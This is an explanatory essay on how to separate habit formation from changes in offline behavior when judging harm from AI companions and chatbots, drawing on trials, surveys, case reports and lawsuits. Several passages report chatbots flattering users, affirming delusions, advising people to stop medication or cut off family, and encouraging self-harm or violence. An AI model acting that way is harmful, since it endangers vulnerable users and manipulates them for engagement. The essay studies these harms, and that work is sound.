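# Telling Habit Formation from Changes in Offline Behavior When Assessing Harm from Engaging AI Products

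## Using a product more and behaving differently elsewhere: two separate claims

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to for company. The user picks or writes a character, which keeps up a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking questions and expressing affection. Most people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for work and errands, but some talk to them for company too, and AI image generators compete for the same time. Parents, legislators and researchers have asked whether these products harm their users. Getting people to use a product more is a different effect from changing what they do when they are not using it. Long hours on an app are evidence about use, but they are evidence about the rest of a person's life only with a further argument, which is often missing.

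Many sources claim, in some form, that companion apps make people withdraw from their friends. The Brookings commentary *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) groups the harms under three headings: bots without guardrails, some of which isolate teenagers from friends and family; addictive design; and constant availability, which may replace real friendships. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guidance page for health care professionals, lists withdrawal from friends and family first among its warning signs. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full chamber in May 2026, list "grooming, addiction, self-harm, and harm to others" together. That list combines addiction, which concerns how a child uses the product,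 with harm to others, which concerns what the child does elsewhere.

Anyone who makes the claim about friends is committed to several things at once:

- People who use the app a lot see less of their friends than people who don't.
- They see less of their friends than they themselves would have seen without the app.
- The app did this by some route. Perhaps the character talked them out of going, or perhaps evenings with it took the place of evenings out.
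- The time with friends was worth more to them than whatever they got instead.

The four points don't include addiction. An app that people find easy to quit could still change how they behave elsewhere, and one they can't stop using might not. A rise in minutes per user isn't evidence for any of the four points.

### Habit formation and behavioral transfer

Habit formation, which economists also call structural state dependence, means that using a product now raises later use of the same product beyond what the person's tastes and circumstances would produce. Someone who has opened the same app every night for a year may simply enjoy it, or may have been lonely all year, and in either case the past use did not cause the present use. Testing for habit formation requires changing people's use for a while, then ending the intervention and measuring their use afterward. A measurement taken after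 an incentive, restriction or assigned task has ended is a persistence test. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people temporary incentives to cut down on social media and found that the effect outlasted the incentives, as one would expect if current use increases later use. A later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues treats habit formation as one of two hallmarks of addiction, the other being self-control problems. These are also distinct, since plenty of people have habits they don't want to break.

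Behavioral transfer is a change in what a person does outside a product, caused by using it. It can happen in two ways. Carry-over is transfer caused by what the product said or showed, as when a chatbot advises someone to stop answering a friend's messages and the person stops. Displacement is transfer caused by the time or occasions the product takes up, whatever its content. For example, a user may spend an evening at home talking to a companion chatbot instead of going out, even if the chatbot recommends going out.

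In these terms, the Brookings headings describe three different mechanisms. A bot that isolates teenagers through what it tells them works by carry-over, a bot that takes the place of friends works by displacement, and addictive design is habit formation, which has not yet affected a friendship. These mechanisms need different remedies. Rewriting a character's lines might fix carry-over but would do little about displacement, while a daily time limit would do roughly the reverse.

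When AI use displaces other activities, the occasions it replaces can matter more than the hours it takes up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for practical tasks, to go without AI assistants for two weeks. Afterwards, 9.2% of the participants' written answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Another 7.7% described turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Asking a chatbot a question may take only thirty seconds, but it can replace a conversation with a colleague. How much time participants had been spending on AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness changed.

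### The four combinations

Since the effects are separate, a person can show either, both or neither.

A man starts talking to an AI character for ten minutes before bed. Two months later he talks to it for two hours, reaches for the phone without deciding to, and has dropped out of his Thursday football game because he's tired and would rather chat. His habit has transferred to his offline behavior. A commuter who used to play solitaire on the train now talks to a chatbot instead, just as automatically, but sees friends as often as before, so that habit has formed without transfer.

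Transfer, meaning a change in offline behavior, can occur without a habit. For example, a woman asks a chatbot once whether to confront her sister about money. She follows the advice, the sisters stop speaking, and she never opens the app again. A student who installs a companion app, gets bored, and deletes it within a few days shows neither transfer nor a habit.

The man and the commuter would both stand out in usage statistics, but the woman would not. People debating addictive design are more likely to overlook her case than the other two.

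Strictly speaking, the commuter's solitaire was displaced. Every added hour of use comes from somewhere, so if any change counted as transfer, every habit would produce it. Transfer should therefore mean a change in a named behavior, such as seeing friends, sleeping or hitting someone. Apart from the content of the product's responses, a habit can change that behavior only by displacement, taking hours or occasions away from it. Two hours taken from television and two hours taken from sleep look identical in a usage log.

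A little arithmetic shows what a habit does contribute. Suppose each extra hour of use today costs *f* minutes with friends, and also raises tomorrow's use by a fraction *h* of an hour, which raises the next day's use by *h* times that, and so on. The total loss from one extra hour is then

*f* × (1 + *h* + *h*² + …) = *f* / (1 − *h*).

If *f* is 15 minutes and *h* is one half, the hour eventually costs 30 minutes with friends. If *h* is 0.9, it costs 150. But if *f* is zero the total is zero, however strong the habit. So habit formation multiplies a harm that has to come from somewhere else. (The numbers are made up, and real habits don't decay this neatly, but the structure survives more complicated versions.)

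### What leads to what

A simple causal diagram of the problem has six boxes: product design, use today, use tomorrow, content seen, offline behavior, and the person's pre-existing traits and circumstances.

A product's design affects how much people use it, because notifications and cliffhangers bring them back, and what content they see, because the company shapes how the character talks. Habit formation is the effect of use today on use tomorrow. Displacement is the direct effect of use today on offline behavior. Use today also exposes people to the content, because they have to open the app to read its messages, and carry-over is the effect of that content on offline behavior.

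In the diagram, prior traits have arrows to nearly everything. Loneliness, free time, a recent breakup or a taste for fantasy can affect how much people use the product today, how much they use it tomorrow, which characters they choose, and how often they see friends. This produces selection, meaning that people who already differ choose different amounts or kinds of use. Even if the only arrows were those leaving the traits box, heavy users would still have fewer friends, and heavy use in one month would still predict heavy use in the next. The Pennsylvania warning sign has this problem, because a teenager who is withdrawing from friends and talks to a chatbot all night may have started withdrawing before the heavy use began.

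People tend to leave out two other causal effects. A product's content affects later use, because a flattering character gives users a reason to come back. Offline behavior also affects later use, because someone who sees friends less often after they move away has more free evenings.

Each arrow, or bundle of arrows, is a quantity that a study could estimate, and each calls for a different experiment.

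| Quantity | Path | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the design | design to use today | a feature of the product | use while the feature is on |
| Habit formation | use today to use tomorrow | amount of use, for a limited time | use after the change has ended |
| Displacement | use today to offline behavior, apart from content | amount of use, with the same kind of content | the named offline behavior |
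| Carry-over | content seen to offline behavior | content, with the same amount of use | the named offline behavior |
| Total effect of access | all paths from use to offline behavior | whether people have the product at all | the named offline behavior |

Displacement and carry-over are hard to separate. Rewriting a character to be more flattering also makes people use it longer, so comparing the two versions mixes the effect of the character's words with the effect of the extra hours. This is a reason to run trials with three groups instead of two.

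### Randomization and the size of effects

A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so each group has about equal numbers of lonely people, busy people and people with many friends. This removes the arrows from prior traits to use and lets researchers attribute later differences between the groups to the condition. Zhao and colleagues randomized 625 people in the United States, assigning 306 to fourteen days without AI assistants and 319 to one day without them. In the table's terms, they estimated the total effect of access by taking access away.

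They reported most results in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of a measure across people, and dividing by it puts a loneliness questionnaire and a count of conversations on a common scale. Loneliness fell 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, and in-person interaction rose 0.18 SD more. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. Few people would notice that change, though it could matter across a very large number of users. The p-value for loneliness was 0.028, which means that if the longer break made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100.

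Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. In the same trial, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the one-day group, a gap of 11.7 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded percentages. The fourteen-day group was also about 16% more likely to finish. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds bigger, so it helps to check which one a headline uses. The gap is also a weakness of the trial, because dropout, unlike group assignment, wasn't random. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to account for dropout and got similar estimates.

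Without randomization, people's existing traits could explain both their use of a product and their behavior elsewhere. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion platform, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were 1 SD higher on intensity of use at the start were 0.43 SD higher a year later, after adjusting for other aspects of chatbot use, how long people had been users, age, gender and relationship status. The paper describes this as engagement reinforcing itself. That may be right, but a stable taste for talking to characters, which the model doesn't adjust for, would produce the same result. At follow-up, people 1 SD higher on intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. That is the right behavior to look at, but the survey asked about it only in the second wave. We therefore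 can't tell from the data whether heavy users had always spent less time with people or had started to, and having little company may have led people to use the app more.

### How close a measure comes to behavior

Transfer is about what people do, and studies often measure something more convenient. For the claim about friends, the options, from furthest to closest, look like this:

1. Attitude: how much someone says they value their friends.
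2. Stated intention: whether they plan to see them this week.
3. Self-reported action: how many friends they say they saw last week.
4. Observed action: what a researcher, a sensor or a log recorded them doing.
5. Official record: what an institution wrote down for its own purposes, such as school attendance, a hospital admission or an arrest.

A Replika user interviewed for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) said, "I don't really see the need for having a social circle." This is weak evidence of a change in offline behavior, because the user could have said it after dropping every friend or while still going out as usual.

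The gap between intention and action is large, and psychologists have measured it many times, mostly for health behavior. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. They also point out that some of the gap in such studies comes from how researchers measure it. The intention and the behavior have to match in target, action, context and time, so a general plan to "be more sociable" can't be tested by counting the dinners someone attended last Tuesday.

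Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report figures relevant to nearly every experiment that ends with a questionnaire. When an intervention produces a medium-to-large change in intention, behavior changes by a small-to-medium amount. Reviews of correlational studies found a correlation between intention and behavior of 0.40 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match, while reviews of experiments that deliberately shifted people's intentions found an effect on behavior of only 0.08 to 0.18. Across many behaviors, people's intentions and their sense of control over the action accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported behavior but 20% of the variation in objectively measured behavior. Part of that difference is probably due to people adjusting their reports to match their intentions.

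The same thing may have happened in the deactivation trial. Two weeks after it ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group, but ChatGPT records from the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference. Because the sample was small and the records cover only ChatGPT, a real reduction could have gone undetected. Still, only the questionnaire results would lead someone using a persistence test to conclude that the break had weakened a habit.

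Official records cover only behavior that reaches an institution. Arrest records are a fairly direct measure of behavior, but they miss most fights. No official records show how often people see their friends, so direct observation is the best available measure, and most studies rely on self-report instead. Companies, however, log every message to the second, so the evidence on how much people use a product can be excellent even when the only evidence on how they treat their friends is a one-item questionnaire.

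## Case reports and lawsuits

Most public claims about chatbot harm begin with one person's story, told by a relative, a lawyer or a doctor. Some of these include chat logs, which can show in great detail what the chatbot said, but it is much harder to learn from these stories what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### What the cases allege

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) gathers cases from journalism, medical journals and court filings. One man came to believe that he was living in a simulation, and a chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and cut all his social ties. A person with bipolar disorder who used a chatbot as a mental health aid developed delusions after heavy use. The chatbot encouraged them to cut off the people helping them, and they were hospitalized with psychosis. A man with a history of mental instability and alcoholism became convinced that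 people were persecuting him. ChatGPT repeatedly agreed, and he killed his mother and then himself.

If these accounts are right, what the chatbots wrote caused much of the harm, so that harm is carry-over. The case of Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man with no psychiatric history, is harder to classify. He developed grandiose delusions during a period when he hardly slept and sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. Lost sleep can contribute to psychosis whatever the chatbot writes, so part of that harm may be displacement.

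Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues studied a larger set in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). They had 185 usable accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Of these, 95 were about the sender and 90 were about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians found delusions in 55% of the accounts, social isolation in 57%, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four accounts described a suicide and five described harm to other people. Only 13% mentioned compulsive chatbot use, so at least three-quarters of the accounts of isolation don't mention it. That fits the idea that a chatbot can change someone's life without the person forming a habit, but people may have left a habit out of their accounts.

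These percentages are uncertain. The share of accounts describing isolation differed by 54 percentage points between first-person accounts and accounts about someone else. When two clinicians coded the same account for harm to others, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal and make no claim about causes or prevalence.

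In October, Futurism covered a review in *JMIR Mental Health* in Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026). The reviewers, from Northeastern University London and King's College London, link extensive use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. In its headline, Futurism wrote that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the review draws on existing research, so its case for causation can't be stronger than the studies it reviews.

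Chat logs are better evidence of what was said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had been through such episodes. When they expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged them in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The logs show that users saw these responses, but finding out whether they acted on them takes evidence from outside the app.

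### Where the lawsuits stand

One of the two most publicized lawsuits over teenagers' deaths is Megan Garcia's, which she filed against Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, with 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

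The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, and the case is still open. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with eleven other cases. Five of the eight cases in the original coordination request concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In August 2026 the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December none of the coordinated cases had produced a verdict. OpenAI also faces a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause that suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*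 (2026).

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and eight attorneys general followed on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. The states took much of this approach from their campaign against Meta, which settled with them in August.

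The social media cases have gone further in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The central claim in the Los Angeles case was that the companies had designed their services to be addictive. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By July both companies were appealing the $6 million award (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

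### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Lawyers for a family whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide have good reasons to challenge the app's design as well as what the chatbot wrote. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars many civil claims against online services over content that third parties supply, and the First Amendment protects speech. Strict product liability, which lets people recover for a defective product without proving negligence, has traditionally not covered services or ideas. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), all three issues will probably matter in the ChatGPT cases, and OpenAI already describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service".

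In earlier cases, courts refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the roleplaying game Dungeons & Dragons as products because the claims concerned the games' ideas, but treated the Lyft and Grindr apps as products because the claims concerned how the apps worked. The Dispatch cites these precedents in its discussion of Garcia's case.

The judge in that case took the same approach in May 2025. She let Garcia's strict liability claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide. The judge reasoned that these conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so they were relevant to the design claims. She also declined, at that stage,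 to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's facts as true, so she did not decide whether the app harmed Setzer.

The legal distinction doesn't match the one between habit formation and behavioral transfer. The attorneys general cite sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, as a way to raise engagement and build dependency, while plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say it reinforced their delusions. Sycophancy may do both, but logs showing that it kept users online longer wouldn't show that it made anyone delusional. Lawyers who want to avoid the speech defenses have an incentive to stress the time people spent online, even when the injury came from a few sentences.

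Some claims don't depend on a habit. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman whose parents say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off her seizure medication, and that she died. If they are right, this is a case of carry-over, meaning a change in offline behavior.

### Judging the cause in a single person

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug. They usually ask four questions:

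- Did the illness begin after the patient took the drug, and within a plausible time?
- Did it improve when the patient stopped?
- Did it return when the patient started again?
- Could something else explain it?

In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues turned questions of this kind into a points scale, which drug-safety reviewers still use. They classify the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, and a possible cause if it is 1 to 4.

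In 2025, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a case detailed enough to apply this to. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been using it intensively, had recently gone short of sleep, and was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. In the logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using the chatbot heavily.

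The timing fits, which adds 2 points, and doctors confirmed the illness directly, which adds 1. Sleep loss and stimulants can each bring on psychosis, so the question about other explanations subtracts 1. Improvement after stopping is worth 1 and return after restarting is worth 2, but readers may disagree about whether to count them, because she recovered while she was also sleeping and taking an antipsychotic, and she relapsed when two other things had changed as well. The total is 5 if both count, making the chatbot a probable cause, and 2 if neither does, making it a possible cause. The lower score seems fairer. If she kept using the chatbot during the months when she was well, its use alone wasn't enough to make her ill.

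Chatbots also fit this method less well than drugs do. A drug reaction usually has a typical delay. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a review of 36 cases from the media, in which people deteriorated anywhere from within 48 hours of first use to months later. With a window that wide, the timing question rules out very little. Stopping is a messy test too. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people can grieve, or show something like withdrawal, when they lose a chatbot they rely on. Someone who gets worse after quitting may be dependent on the product, and the chatbot may still have caused the earlier trouble. (When a company withdraws a model, everyone who uses it stops at once, which makes for a better test than one patient.)

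OpenAI's defense against the Raine family relies on other explanations for Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Raine had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His prior risk makes it more likely that he would have attempted suicide anyway. But a harmful reply is also most likely to cause an attempt in someone already at risk. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know how often similar teenagers die by suicide without using a chatbot, and no single case contains that information.

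### The base-rate problem

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% express suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the last figure as evidence that some users have become, or may become, emotionally dependent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so these shares come to roughly 490,000 people in the first group and 1.05 million in each of the other two.

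These are counts of people whose conversations contained signs of distress. How many were in distress because of ChatGPT depends on how many would have been in distress that week anyway, which OpenAI's figures don't include. If ChatGPT raised the number of users with suicidal plans by a tenth, about 955,000 of the 1.05 million would have had such plans without it, and about 95,000 would not. If it instead talked 100,000 people out of their plans, 1.15 million would have had such plans without it. The published share would be 0.15% in both cases.

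The same problem applies to deaths. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 63,000 such deaths among them each year, even if the product had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would have mentioned their distress to it. We might therefore see a few dozen lawsuits whether ChatGPT caused no deaths or a thousand.

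Rarity creates a measurement problem as well. Suppose that 0.05% of users really are psychotic or manic in a given week, and that OpenAI's detector catches 80% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others. It would report 0.07%, and more than 40% of the people it flagged would be well. (I made up the error rates, but a detector this accurate would be a very good one.)

The attachment figure has a different weakness in that, like minutes of use, it isn't evidence about anyone's friendships. The product does play a part in causing the attachment, but only by definition, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it.

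### What cases are good for

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible. If a chatbot urges someone in a logged conversation to stop seeing their family, and the person then stops and gives the chatbot's reasons, then carry-over of that kind can happen. Cases also suggest which mechanisms researchers should test. For example, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that a user and a chatbot can form a feedback loop, in which the user's beliefs shape the replies and the replies strengthen the beliefs. An experiment can test this by varying how agreeable the chatbot is.

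Cases can also reveal severe harms that are too rare for trials to detect. Zhao and colleagues' trial had 625 participants. If a product caused psychosis in 1 user in 10,000, a trial that size would have about a 6% chance of including even one person affected, and researchers would have no way to tell that person from someone whose psychosis had another cause. Among 700 million users, the same risk would affect 70,000 people. To detect harms this rare, a trial would need far more participants than any chatbot trial has had so far.

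Case reports alone have sometimes come close to settling a causal question. In 1961 doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, largely from clusters of cases, which stood out because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. Psychosis and suicide are much more common, so case reports are weaker evidence that chatbots cause them. The closest thing to a distinctive sign in the chatbot cases is the belief that the AI is conscious, which Morrin and colleagues found in 46% of the accounts with clear delusions. But people with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, so some of these users would probably have had other delusions without chatbots.

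Most of the harms in those accounts began between April and September 2025. In April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations that month. Either change could have made delusions worse, and so could the growth in the number of users. These explanations can't be separated using the accounts, because the support group heard only from people who reported harm.

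## Surveys and usage logs of problematic use

Unlike support groups, surveys include people with no complaints about chatbots, so researchers can compare them with people who have complaints. Most surveys on the subject measure problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that comes with trouble in daily life. Researchers add up the answers to a short questionnaire and check whether people with high scores are lonelier, sleep worse or get lower grades.

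### Where the questions come from

The questionnaires grew out of research on gambling and drugs. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that any behavioral addiction has six components. The activity dominates the person's thinking (salience), changes their mood, and must increase to keep having the same effect (tolerance). The person feels bad without it (withdrawal), has trouble with other people or with work because of it (conflict), and goes back to it after trying to stop (relapse). The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists nine similar criteria for internet gaming disorder, which it treats as a condition needing more research. The World Health Organization has made gaming disorder a full diagnosis. Neither organization recognizes an addiction to social media, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out.

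Researchers most often measure social media addiction with the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. *Prevalence and factors associated with social media addiction among undergraduate students* describes its six questions, one for each of Griffiths's components of addiction. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 6 to 30. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* replaced "Facebook" with "Instagram" in an earlier scale and counted a total of 24 or more as addictive behavior.

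Researchers also adapted many chatbot scales from existing ones. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the gaming criteria. Other studies adapted the Bergen scale or scales for smartphones and computers, and one took seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction. Almost all the studies were surveys, mostly done at a single point in time, and more than half were of college students.

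One study of "AI dependence" in the review asked people whether they agreed with these statements, among others:

- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT."
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend."
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information."

Agreeing with the first suggests a loss of control, and agreeing with the second suggests affection. Someone might agree with the third because ChatGPT is good at finding information. The total score could reflect any of these, so two people with the same total may have little in common. Dagnino and colleagues also object that most scales take all their criteria from behavioral addiction and so assume that AI use works like gambling or gaming. I think this is the more serious complaint, because everyone who fills in an addiction questionnaire gets an addiction score, including people whose use has nothing to do with addiction.

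### When the score already contains the harm

The Bergen question about conflict is whether social media use has hurt a person's work or studies. One of the gaming criteria is having lost or endangered a relationship, job or educational opportunity. *Validation of the Instagram Addiction Scale in Greek Youth* reports that eight of the scale's fifteen questions concern effects on people's social lives, including one on how often they prefer "the excitement of Instagram instead of being with your close friends". *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that some measures of AI dependence also include negative effects on the rest of a person's life.

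These questions count offline harm toward the addiction score. Two students might both answer 4 to five of the six Bergen questions, for 20 points each. If one answers 1 to the question about work and studies and the other answers 4, their totals are 21 and 24, and a cut-off of 24 classifies only the second as addicted. If a researcher then reports that addicted students do worse at college, part of that finding comes from using harm to their studies to classify them as addicted.

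If the answers to the six questions were uncorrelated and varied equally, the total would still have a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with each answer, because each contributes a sixth of the total's variance. A researcher who asked the same students again whether social media had hurt their studies, and got the same answers, would therefore find a correlation of 0.41 between addiction scores and academic harm, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect.

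A diagnostic questionnaire needs to ask about harm, because otherwise a psychiatrist would diagnose people who are only enthusiastic gamers. But researchers shouldn't treat the same score as a cause of harm, since it already includes harm. They could avoid this problem by dropping the harm questions from the score and measuring harm separately, for example with grades from the college.

The questions are also weak because they leave respondents to judge cause and effect. A student whose grades fell after a breakup, and who was also on Instagram a lot, has to decide whether Instagram hurt her studies. To answer correctly, she would need to know what her grades would have been without it, which is what researchers run trials to find out.

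Problematic-use scales are not much better as evidence of habit formation. Trouble cutting down suggests a self-control problem instead. A question about failed attempts to quit comes closer, but a person's memory of returning to an app doesn't show whether they returned because of earlier use or because they still liked it, so a persistence test is still needed.

### What people report and what the logs record

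People are poor at estimating how much they use digital media, though this should be easier to ask about than addiction. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both asked people about their use, mostly of phones and social media, and logged it. Across 44 studies the correlation between the two measures was 0.38, which means they share about 14% of their variation. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Of the other 46, half were too high and half too low, so there is no simple correction.

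Errors like these can hide a real relationship or create a false one. If logged use correlated 0.20 with loneliness, and reporting errors were unrelated to loneliness, a survey would find a correlation of about 0.08 (0.20 × 0.38). But if lonely people tend to overestimate their time on an app, perhaps because they feel bad about it, reported use will correlate with loneliness even if actual use doesn't.

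Scores on problematic-use questionnaires matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. The questionnaires may be bad, or they may measure something other than hours. Two hours a night is a problem for someone who has to get up at five but may not be for others. Either way, a study that finds an effect of problematic use hasn't found an effect of time spent, and a law that limits time might do little about problematic use.

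People also misjudge what they use chatbots for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had 52 people describe their AI use and then donate their chat histories, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. The study focused on "Oracle" use, in which people ask a chatbot subjective questions about their own lives. When an Oracle use was among someone's three most common uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or didn't mention it 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Surveys would therefore undercount personal advice, which matters for carry-over because it is the kind of content most likely to change what someone does. Nineteen of the 52 also said they intended to cut down on Oracle use, but that doesn't show whether they did.

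A study cited by *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) found a larger gap: 92.9% of users behaved in companionship-like ways in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of the gap may come from people not noticing or not admitting what they do. But since the chat-log method found companionship in nearly everyone's chats, it may be counting ordinary friendliness. The wording of the survey question matters too. In their survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose one main purpose from four, then switched to separate ratings for each purpose after seeing how often the purposes overlapped.

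Logs are also subject to selection, because people choose whether to share them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) draws on chats that 237 Character.AI users exported through a browser extension. Compared with other participants, these donors were more likely to be single, had used the platform longer, and told the characters more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but adjustment works only for differences that the survey measured or the statistical model can infer.

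*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* (2025), published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combines an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users. Classifiers found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most voice-mode messages on a given day. People in that small group were significantly more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

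This is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% figure. The studies covered different users, and probably different products, but differing definitions of an emotional conversation must also explain some of the gap. Emotional use is concentrated in a small group, so if it harms people, most of the harm falls on too few users to move the platform's average much.

The platform study is good evidence about engagement, but it contains no data on what users did after closing the app. A user who calls ChatGPT a friend may have many other friends or none, and a user with none may have had none before using ChatGPT. The correlations can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason the collaboration also ran the randomized trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

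### Feeling addicted and showing the symptoms

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, roughly representative of the platform's users in the country, to compare how addicted people felt with their symptoms. Of these, 18% said they felt somewhat addicted and 5% substantially addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Nature Asia summarizes the study in *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), and the percentages come from NDTV's *New study shows most Instagram use is habit, not addiction*.

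Two percent of 380 is about eight people, so the true share could easily be 1% or 4%. The average age was 44, and teenagers might answer differently. Still, the gap is large enough that people calling themselves addicted in a poll shouldn't count as evidence of a disorder. Anderson and Wood blame the gap on news coverage that uses the term "social media addiction" loosely.

They think most heavy use is habit. That may well be right, but it remains an interpretation, because a survey can't show that past use caused present use. Even if they are right, that wouldn't make Instagram harmless, because someone who scrolls until one in the morning from habit loses as much sleep as someone who does it from addiction.

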